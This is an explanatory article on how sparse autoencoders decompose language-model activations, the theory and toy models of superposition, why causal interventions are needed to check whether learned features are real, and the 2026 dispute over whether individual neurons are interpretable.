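# Superposition and sparse autoencoder features: how causal tests check whether they are real

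## Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and the SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a very large learned dictionary. Many of the entries look meaningful. For example, OpenAI researchers found an entry for GPT-4 that responds to remarks about human failings, such as a sentence about a father who wasn't perfect (Shu, Wu and colleagues, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

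SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides that work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. An SAE is a way to do the first step. Researchers then have to test whether the model computes with those parts or whether they are only a convenient way for people to describe its activity. The most direct tests change a part and measure the effect on the output.

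### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the main activation is the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector holds 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an old public model that interpretability researchers still use often.

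Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block, which works on one position at a time. The MLP block multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

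A single neuron might plausibly mean something, but there is much less reason to expect this of a single coordinate of the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains why. If two matrices are applied in succession with nothing in between, the output is xW₁W₂. Inserting any rotation O and its inverse gives xW₁OO⁻¹W₂, which changes the coordinates of the intermediate vector but not the output. The same applies to the residual stream, because components read it and write to it through matrices whose weights can absorb a rotation of the whole stream.

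When a nonlinear function is applied to activations, rotating them beforehand and rotating back afterwards can change the result. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The choice of axes therefore matters for neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis somewhat encourages the network's concepts to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

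Trained models do favour some axes, although the algebra gives them no reason to. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model of 200 million parameters and found that a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that reached extreme values. This should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Yet when they rotated a whole model at random, its performance barely changed, so the model did not need the special axes. By elimination, they suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this with a model of 12 million parameters, in which the special axes disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) still treats the rotation argument as standard, and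 adds the per-coordinate multipliers in normalisation layers as another exception. The basic architecture therefore leaves the axes arbitrary, though training makes some of them special, and we should not expect any given coordinate to stand for a concept.

### Features as directions

If the coordinates mean little, concepts have to live somewhere else. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature, meaning each property that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation is then a sum of those directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present:

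h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

The best-known evidence that models represent features as directions comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Directions are also easy for the next layer to use. Each neuron there starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a more complicated encoding would take several layers to undo. Only the map from features to activations has to be linear, so the computation that decides whether a text is sarcastic can still be arbitrarily complex.

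"Feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues tentatively settled on a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. They also considered counting any function of the input, which would include mixtures such as "cat plus car", and counting only what people can understand, which would exclude anything a model has learned that people haven't. Researchers therefore have no agreed list of the true features of a real language model, which makes testing an SAE much harder.

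The superposition hypothesis is that the model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, so with more than 768 features, some of their directions must overlap. This claim is separate from the linear representation hypothesis, because a model with 768 features at right angles would satisfy that hypothesis without superposition.

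Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, led people to suspect superposition. Shu and colleagues mention one that reacts to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is not conclusive evidence of superposition, because features whose directions sit at an angle to the neuron axes would produce the same mixture, even in a network with more dimensions than features. Elhage and colleagues did produce superposition in very small networks, where they controlled the features.

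Even if both hypotheses are right, researchers still have to find the directions, which carry no labels, don't follow the axes, and may outnumber them. The search may not have a unique answer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that neither hypothesis guarantees that a learned dictionary recovers the intended concepts.

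### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation h, a vector of d numbers, and computes a much longer vector z:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

It then tries to rebuild the activation from z:

ĥ = b + Dz

W_enc and D are learned matrices, b_enc and b are learned vectors, and f is a function that leaves most entries of z at zero. Some versions subtract a constant vector from h before encoding it. Each entry of z is a latent. Column j of D, written dⱼ, is the decoder direction of latent j. When the latent is active, it adds zⱼdⱼ to the reconstruction. The full reconstruction is b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, which has the same form as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis, but with learned directions in place of the true ones. Researchers hope that if a short sum reconstructs h accurately, its terms will match those in the model's own representation.

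Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a great many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. Ω is a penalty that grows as z becomes less sparse, and λ sets its strength. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, and training uses no labels. People name the latents afterwards, mostly by looking at the text that activates each one. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a large SAE, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

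The formula does not refer to concepts or to what the later layers do with h, and this omission matters more than any detail of architecture. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by scattering its directions densely through the space. Such an SAE would be sparse and accurate but reveal no structure.

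### Shrinkage, and other ways to keep latents off

The natural measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero latents, written L0. L0 changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero between them, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Earlier SAEs therefore used a ReLU for f and penalised the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' absolute values.

That penalty also causes shrinkage. If a feature is present with strength a and its latent has a decoder direction of length one, training minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's activation. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, so with a = 2 and λ = 0.5, the activation is 1.75. The SAE identifies the right feature but understates its strength, and this happens for every active latent. An SAE could also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all its latents and doubling the length of its decoder directions. To prevent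 this, people usually hold the decoder directions at length one, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues explain in *Jumping Ahead* (2024).

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then re-optimising only the latents' strengths. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, the strengths rose on average. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the test on a toy network with 32 features and 8 dimensions. The strengths rose by 22.5 percent and the squared error fell by 91 percent. These figures come from a toy network, and the size of the bias will vary with λ, but its direction matches the algebra. The bias affects any ranking of latents by strength and any experiment that sets a latent to a chosen value.

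The TopK SAE drops the penalty. Its encoder keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is k by construction and no penalty shrinks the numbers it keeps. In Bal's test, the average strength changed by 0.05 percent. The drawback is that every token gets k latents, whether it is a comma or a word central to an argument. Latents that are never among the k largest also receive no training signal and go dead. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent of latents die; with them, 7 percent died in their largest SAE.

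*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduces a method that lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. It keeps the n × k largest latent values across a batch of n activations. Because a token's latents would then depend on the rest of the batch, BatchTopK switches after training to a fixed cut-off, estimated by averaging the smallest value kept in each of many batches. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the same method.

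JumpReLU learns a separate threshold θ for each latent during training. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a threshold because the encoder often produces a small positive value when a feature is absent, and a ReLU lets that value through. Lowering the encoder's bias removes these false positives, but it also reduces the latent's value by the same amount when the feature is present. A threshold removes them without that reduction. They penalise L0 directly and, because it has no useful gradient, train with an approximate one that acts only when a value is close to the threshold.

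On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at equal sparsity. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but that its results against JumpReLU are mixed. These gains in reconstruction accuracy at a given sparsity do not show that the latents correspond to anything the model uses.

### Why correlation is not enough

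Even if a latent is active on every positive film review and inactive on every negative one, the model may not use it to judge reviews. An activation can hold information that no later layer uses for that task, and a latent can track that information perfectly. The latent may also be tracking something that merely accompanies praise, such as exclamation marks. Probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a concept from activations, have the same weakness. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

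Interventions test for the difference by changing the model's internal values. Ablation sets a latent or neuron to zero, or to its average value, and measures how the output changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation, often on text where the latent was inactive, to change the model's behaviour. Activation patching runs the model on two inputs and copies an internal value from one run into the other, to see whether the second run's output shifts towards the first's. When the value comes from an SAE, careful experimenters add the reconstruction error back in so that the SAE's inaccuracy is not mistaken for an effect of the edit.

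### Four things "real" can mean

Arguments over whether a latent is a "real feature" often run several claims together. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four.

Recovery means that the SAE has found a direction that is truly there. The usual score is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Bal counts a score of 0.90 or higher as a match. Scoring recovery requires knowing the true direction, which is possible in synthetic data but not in an ordinary language model, because there is no agreed list of its features.

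A different claim is that a latent's label predicts when it is active. The label "active on praise" should hold for text that nobody looked at when writing the label, including text that resembles praise but isn't. Labels tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" still got a high score.

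Mechanistic faithfulness is a demanding standard that requires the unmodified model to compute with the variable the explanation names. A label can't establish this, and Lamsiyah and colleagues rate even a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as only moderate evidence. They also want tests of other routes through the network.

A feature's usefulness depends on the task. Features that mark the language of a text help someone who wants to control a model's output language, but the same information interferes with a search engine meant to match meaning across languages.

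Lamsiyah and colleagues, following an earlier argument by Makelov and colleagues, give a small worked example of how much these can differ. When the property is sentiment, the example uses a tiny model whose activations have three numbers. A positive review produces (2, 0, 1) and a negative review produces (0, 0, 0). The model's score for "positive" is the second number plus the third, so the scores are 1 and 0. One latent reads and writes along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2.

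The latent's strength is 1.41 on the positive review and 0 on the negative one, so the description "active on positive reviews" is right. The latent also works for steering this model, since copying its contribution into the negative review changes the activation to (1, 1, 0), which scores 1, the same as a positive review. Ablation has the expected effect too. Removing the latent's contribution from the positive review leaves (1, −1, 1) and lowers the score to 0.

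But the model never used the latent. Without intervention, the second coordinate is 0 for both reviews, and nothing downstream reads the first. The difference in score comes entirely from the third coordinate, which the latent does not affect. The patch carries information from the first coordinate into the second, creating a route that did not exist before. Ablation misleads for a related reason, since it pushes the second coordinate to −1, a value it takes in neither review. Patching either of these two coordinates alone reveals the problem, because the score stays at 0. The latent also fails on recovery, since its cosine similarity is 0.71 with the unused first coordinate and 0 with the third, which determines the score.

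This is a constructed case, and Lamsiyah and colleagues do not suggest that every trained SAE behaves this way. Interventions can also make the opposite error and miss a feature that the model does use. If the model has a second route to the same answer, ablating the feature may change nothing.

An SAE can recover a feature's direction even when the matching latent fails to show that the feature is present. In the better of two SAEs that Bal tested on the toy network, 2 of 22 features had a matching latent with a cosine similarity above 0.999 that was never active when its feature appeared alone. In both cases, the toy network had stored two features in opposite directions along one line. The SAE had learned a single latent for that line, and because its latents cannot go negative, the latent was active for only one of the two features.

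## Why a network would store more features than it has dimensions

A space of 768 dimensions has room for far more than 768 directions if they only have to be almost perpendicular. Two directions drawn at random typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√768, or ±0.036. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about fitting points into fewer dimensions, implies that if every pair may overlap by some small fixed amount, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks store features in directions that overlap slightly, so that more of them fit.

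### What the overlap costs

A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. Other active features with overlapping directions shift this reading, which researchers call interference. At an overlap of 0.036, one other feature of strength 1 shifts the reading by 0.036. If the directions are random, k such features together shift it by roughly √k × 0.036. The shift is about 0.16 for 20 features and about 1 for 768, which is as large as the signal from a feature of strength 1.

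The damage from interference therefore depends on how many features are active at once, so a model can store a very large number of features as long as few of them are active together. The argument relies on this sparsity, which is plausible for language. Most tokens, to use an example from Elhage and colleagues, have nothing to do with Martin Luther King.

Arranging the directions more cleverly doesn't reduce their overlap much. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a lower limit called the Welch bound. Among 100,000 directions in 768 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.036 or more. They also warn that well-separated directions can still produce indistinguishable combinations. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane are as spread out as possible, but they add up to zero, so an activation with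 all three features equally active is identical to one with none.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions d are enough for n features if at most k are active at once. The answer depends on how the features are read. An algorithm that searches for the sparsest combination matching the activation needs d of about k log(n/k), by classical results in compressed sensing. If a single dot product has to read each feature, d must grow almost as fast as k². Random directions illustrate where the square comes from. If their overlaps are below ε/k, then k active features together disturb a reading by less than ε, but random directions only overlap that little when d is about (k/ε)² log n. In both cases n can still be exponential in d.

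A network's next layer and an SAE's encoder are both much closer to the second kind of reader. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to the dot product does not avoid the limit when the task is to classify on/off features.

The direction used to read one feature has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions along which the others are written. The writing directions themselves can overlap, contrary to the usual picture of nearly perpendicular features. For example, suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.8, 0.6), which overlap heavily. Reading "cat" with (1, −1.33) gives 1 for "cat" and almost exactly 0 for "happy". For the same reason, a latent's encoder direction, which reads a feature, can differ from its decoder direction, which writes it.

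### The toy model

These results concern what is possible. To find out whether training produces such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of made-up feature values, so the true features are known. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

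h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The transpose Wᵀ reads each feature along the same direction that W wrote it. Training minimises the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a stand-in for how much a real feature would help a real model.

If we remove the ReLU, the network represents only as many features as it has dimensions, and keeps the most important ones. With the ReLU, the number depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues gave one network five features and two dimensions. On dense inputs, it represented the two most important features at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

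The reason shows up in the loss when only feature i is active, with strength 1, and the biases are zero:

Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term falls to zero when the network represents feature i at full length. The second is interference with the outputs for the other features. Without the ReLU, every overlap would add to the loss, whatever its sign. The ReLU turns negative outputs into zero, which is correct for an inactive feature, so negative overlaps add nothing to the loss here. This is why opposite directions work so well. A pentagon also has positive overlaps of 0.31 between neighbours. The network can suppress the resulting interference with a negative bias, but this also weakens the true signals a little.

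### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and a single dimension. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, independently of the other. With weights +1 and −1 and zero biases, h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

If neither feature is active, both outputs are correctly zero. If only one is active, the network rebuilds it exactly and the other output stays at zero. Errors occur only when both are active. For example, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3 give h = 0.5 and outputs of 0.5 and 0, so both outputs are too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. In general the squared error is 2·min(x₁, x₂)². The smaller of two independent uniform numbers has density 2(1 − t), so the average of its square is

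∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6

The average error when both are active is therefore 1/3. This happens with probability p², so the expected loss of packing is p²/3.

The alternative is to keep feature 1 and give up on feature 2. The best constant guess for feature 2 is its mean, p/2, which the bias can supply. The loss is then the variance of x₂. Since the average of x₂² is p/3, the variance is p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4. Packing wins when

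p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4

which simplifies to p < 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.05, packing costs 0.00083 and dropping a feature costs 0.0160, about 19 times as much. The gap keeps widening as p falls, because one loss shrinks with p² and the other only with p.

The ReLU is essential because, without it, the same weights would produce an error whenever either feature was active. The total error would be 2p/3, which for any p is worse than dropping a feature.

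The 4/7 threshold depends on the features' importance and distribution. Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, no greater than 1. Packing then gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6 and dropping the second feature gives I(p/3 − p²/4), so packing has the lower loss when p < 4I/(2 + 5I). For a feature a tenth as important as its partner, that means p below 0.16. Shi and colleagues analyze features that are always 0 or 1. For these, packing gives a loss of 2p² and predicting the mean of a dropped feature gives p − p², so the threshold is 1/3. They also show that the best linear reader of the packed dimension explains half of each feature's variance however rare the features are, while the ReLU reader comes arbitrarily close to explaining all of it as the features become rarer. A weak result from a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a feature is absent.

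Besides packing both features or dropping one, the network can store a blend of the two. Tom McGrath showed this in a comment published with the toy-model paper, where he solved the version without biases exactly. The blend can be the best solution when both features are important and often active, and its two weights are then nearly equal, at about 0.71 each. With equal importance, these weights also give a loss of p/3 − p²/4.

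### From two features to many

Elhage and colleagues mapped the two-feature case by training ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. They found three regions with sharp boundaries between them. The second feature was left out in one, shared the dimension with the first in another, and had the dimension to itself in the third. They call this map a phase diagram, by analogy with ice, water and steam. In the worked example, the boundary is sharp because the two loss formulas cross at p = 4/7 with different slopes, so the best solution jumps from one set of weights to a quite different one.

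To describe larger networks, they defined the dimensionality of a feature, roughly the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature whose direction has length one and is perpendicular to all the others has D = 1. Each member of the packed pair above has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and an ignored feature has D near zero. The D values of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

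In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions as sparsity changed. The most persistent cluster was at 1/2, for opposite pairs, with others at 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these neat shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model. For example, they depend on the features being independent. When features tended to occur together, the network kept them perpendicular if possible and otherwise placed them side by side, sometimes merging them into one direction. Features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other.

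Bal repeated the experiment with 20 dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features, at seven sparsity levels and with three random seeds for each combination. With 20 features, each got its own dimension at every sparsity level and the loss fell to about zero, so these networks did not share dimensions when they had enough of them. With more features, sharing appeared as sparsity rose. With 40 features, 74 percent were already in superposition at sparsity S = 0.3. From S = 0.8 upwards, no feature had its own dimension in the networks with 40, 80 or 160 features.

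Bal reports that on fully dense inputs, every feature had a dedicated dimension even with 160 features, which is impossible in 20 dimensions. The error probably comes from the formula, which leaves out the rescaling of Wᵢ to length one. This makes no difference for directions that already have length one, but it can give a value of 1 to a feature that the network has almost entirely dropped.

The same omission probably explains a "third regime" that Bal describes at 160 features and S = 0.99, where every feature was well represented but had a dimensionality of only 0.08. Multiplying 0.08 by the average squared length, 1.40, restores the original definition and gives 0.11, close to the largest possible average of 20/160, or 0.125. This looks like ordinary superposition, spread almost evenly over all the features.

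Overlapping features and mixed neurons can also arise without any shortage of dimensions, which matters for anyone looking for superposition in a trained network. In the first run, with 20 features in 20 dimensions, 8 percent of features seemed to be in superposition at S = 0.95 and 82 percent at S = 0.99, although the network had no need to share. Very sparse features appear in few batches, so the network learns them slowly, and 1,500 training steps were too few. The overlap vanished when Bal trained for 8,000 steps. Shi and colleagues describe a related result by Lecomte and colleagues, in which random starting weights put several features on one neuron and regularisation kept them there, even though every feature could have had its own neuron.

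### Computing with shared neurons

So far the network has only had to store features and reproduce them. A real layer also computes new features, such as "this is a question and it is about a dog", and interference can cause errors in that computation too.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing each feature separately takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. On dense inputs, each neuron served a single feature. As the inputs became sparser, more neurons served several features, until all of them did.

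In one observed arrangement, a neuron reads two features with weights 2 and −1/2 and writes to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's value is 2, so it correctly adds 1 to the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the neuron correctly adds 1 to the second output and wrongly adds only 1/4 to the first. Most of the interference is therefore from the first feature to the second output. Another neuron pushes the second output below zero whenever the first feature would interfere with it, and the final ReLU sets that negative value to zero.

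In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a cleaner task, computing the logical AND of every pair of on/off features. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so it needs 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both features in a pair indicates whether both are on. Other features sometimes activate those neurons too, but averaging keeps the error small if few features are on at once.

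The number of neurons needed for m features grows only as a power of log m, or roughly as √m if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Both results describe growth at very large m. Shi and colleagues point out that the relevant power, log⁸ m, is about 25 billion for a million features, so the formula gives no practical estimate for a real layer.

Chaining such layers is harder because the errors accumulate. Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct the errors after each step, which lets a network with d neurons per layer imitate a sparse logic circuit about d^1.5 wide, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. If real models correct errors similarly, a small push to an activation might have almost no effect on the output. Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence from GPT-2 small, where the output barely changes when an activation moves within a small region around its original value.

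Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on how many features a layer can compute in this way. Suppose a network has a fixed architecture, and its weights determine which n ANDs it computes and in which order. The ANDs can come in n! orders, and specifying one order takes about n log n bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, d neurons in each and a fixed number of bits per weight can hold only about d² bits. So d must be at least about √(n log n), and d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d features. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit and makes no errors, provided at most two input features are active.

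Doubling the number of dimensions therefore roughly squares the number of features a layer can store, while doubling the number of neurons only about quadruples the number it can compute. The limit on computation applies to a design that must be able to produce any list of ANDs, but a single special function can need far fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues use fewer because computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute.

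These constructions are designed by hand, and training might never find them. But Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found shared codes of this general kind in small networks trained on logical formulas. Braun and colleagues appeared to have another example when they trained 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions and got a lower loss than computing 50 of them perfectly would give. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to an accident of the set-up, which had mixed a little of the other inputs into each target. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

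The loss function also mattered. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the clean version of the task. With squared error, it computed only half of the 100 functions. When they instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, the network spread its neurons over all 100. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tried, so the network was computing with these patterns.

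### What the mathematics leaves open

A language model is trained to predict the next token, not to reconstruct a list of features. Whether storing more features than dimensions lowers its loss therefore depends on how often the features are active, how much each one improves prediction, and how much confusing them harms prediction. Nobody has measured these quantities for all of a language model's features, because nobody has identified them all. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of real features are sparse.

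Elhage and colleagues argue that their toy models fit what researchers see in real ones, such as layers where some neurons respond to a single feature and others to several. Neurons of the second kind could have other causes, though. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real models but are much less sure that its geometry will. Liu and colleagues make a more quantitative argument. Their toy model predicts that when features are strongly superposed, loss falls in proportion to 1/d as the width d grows. Shi and colleagues report that the fit to open language models gave an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1, but they don't take the match to show that interference causes the trend.

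The theory also gives a reason not to trust a feature merely because it can be read from the network's activations. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of its inputs readable with a dot product. Nobody trained that layer to compute ANDs, and no later layer uses them. For the same reason, they doubt that a model uses all the features SAEs find.

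## What trained networks show: single neurons or shared directions

Trained networks come with no list of features to check against, so researchers looked for signs of superposition in individual neurons, which are the easiest part to inspect. For years they found neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but in 2026 several groups re-examined the neurons and argued that most of them are interpretable.

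### Cats, cars and dogs

The best-known mixed neuron is in InceptionV1, a model that classifies photographs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that the neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether it was detecting a shape that cats and cars share, they used feature visualization, which adjusts an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. This produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared shape.

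Mixed neurons make a network much harder to follow. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately.

Olah and colleagues suspected that the network spreads features over several neurons to fit more of them in, and they called this superposition. In their example, according to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a neuron that detected cars seemed to connect to many polysemantic neurons, including some that looked like dog detectors. The researchers thought the network stored "car" as a pattern across those neurons, and that later neurons could recover it.

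Single neurons seemed even harder to interpret in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the paper's interpretability rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Also in 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent.

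Sparse probing, in which a classifier may read only a few neurons, also seemed to support the view that single neurons often represent several unrelated concepts. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* cites a 2023 paper by Gurnee and colleagues as part of the evidence for this view.

But mixed neurons can arise without superposition. Feature directions may not follow the neuron axes, and Bricken and colleagues explain that the training loss can also favour mixed neurons. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common inputs A, B, C and D that never occur together. Each is followed by a different token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network can predict the token after A perfectly but must split its probability evenly among three tokens for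 the other inputs, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network must always split its probability between two tokens, but the loss is only ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got mixed neurons.

In this example it makes no difference which two inputs share the neuron, but it does matter if some inputs call for the same prediction. Suppose the same token follows both A and B. A neuron that is on for both allows a perfect prediction half of the time, and the loss falls to ½ ln 2, or 0.35, while pairing A with C still gives a loss of 0.69. The training pressure that produces mixed neurons can therefore also favour mixtures of inputs that have something in common. The 2026 dispute is largely about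 whether real neurons mix related inputs in this way.

### Recursive generalization

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its standard examples. *Zoom In* showed only one circuit in which a feature spread over unrelated neurons, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. Cammarata also reports that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car feature. If nothing uses that combination, the network can't be using it to store the feature, so Cammarata attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition.

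Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and finds 99 to 100 percent of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, Cammarata also found that neurons in smaller networks responded to broader categories, rather than to more unrelated things as superposition would lead us to expect. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had several, each for a particular kind.

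I would expect an image classifier to be an easy case, 

though, because its last layer sits right next to the category labels. InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons there for 1,000 categories, so it had little need to share them. The judgement that a neuron is "easy to interpret" is also Cammarata's own.

Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixtures arise through recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends during training from one pattern to a neighbouring one, and from there to the next. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its first and last patterns unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, features are packed together because they interfere little with each other, whether or not they have anything in common.

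People can find a link between almost any two things, which is a problem for this explanation. Watching a neuron develop is better evidence than a link thought of afterwards, but nobody can watch every neuron. Researchers could measure the problem by showing raters real pairs of patterns mixed with randomly shuffled pairs and counting how often they call the shuffled ones related.

### Two poles per neuron

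Cammarata's headline figure for language models counts neuron "poles". Most current models compute a neuron's activation a from two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a second number u:

a = SiLU(g) · u

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, equal to g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). It gives 2.86 for g = 3 and −0.14 for g = −3. With g = 3, the activation a = SiLU(g)·u is 5.7 if u is 2 and −5.7 if u is −2. The neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector, so it adds a positive multiple of w when the activation is positive and a negative multiple when it is negative. The two signs are called the neuron's poles, and they can respond to quite different text.

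Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

Counting poles separately makes neurons look more specialized. If every neuron in a layer had one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole, every pole would pass, but the layer would hold twice as many features as neurons. The opposite pairs in the toy networks have this same arrangement, which is the simplest kind of superposition. The 90 percent figure is therefore compatible with a good deal of superposition, but not with the jumbles of many unrelated concepts that earlier researchers described.

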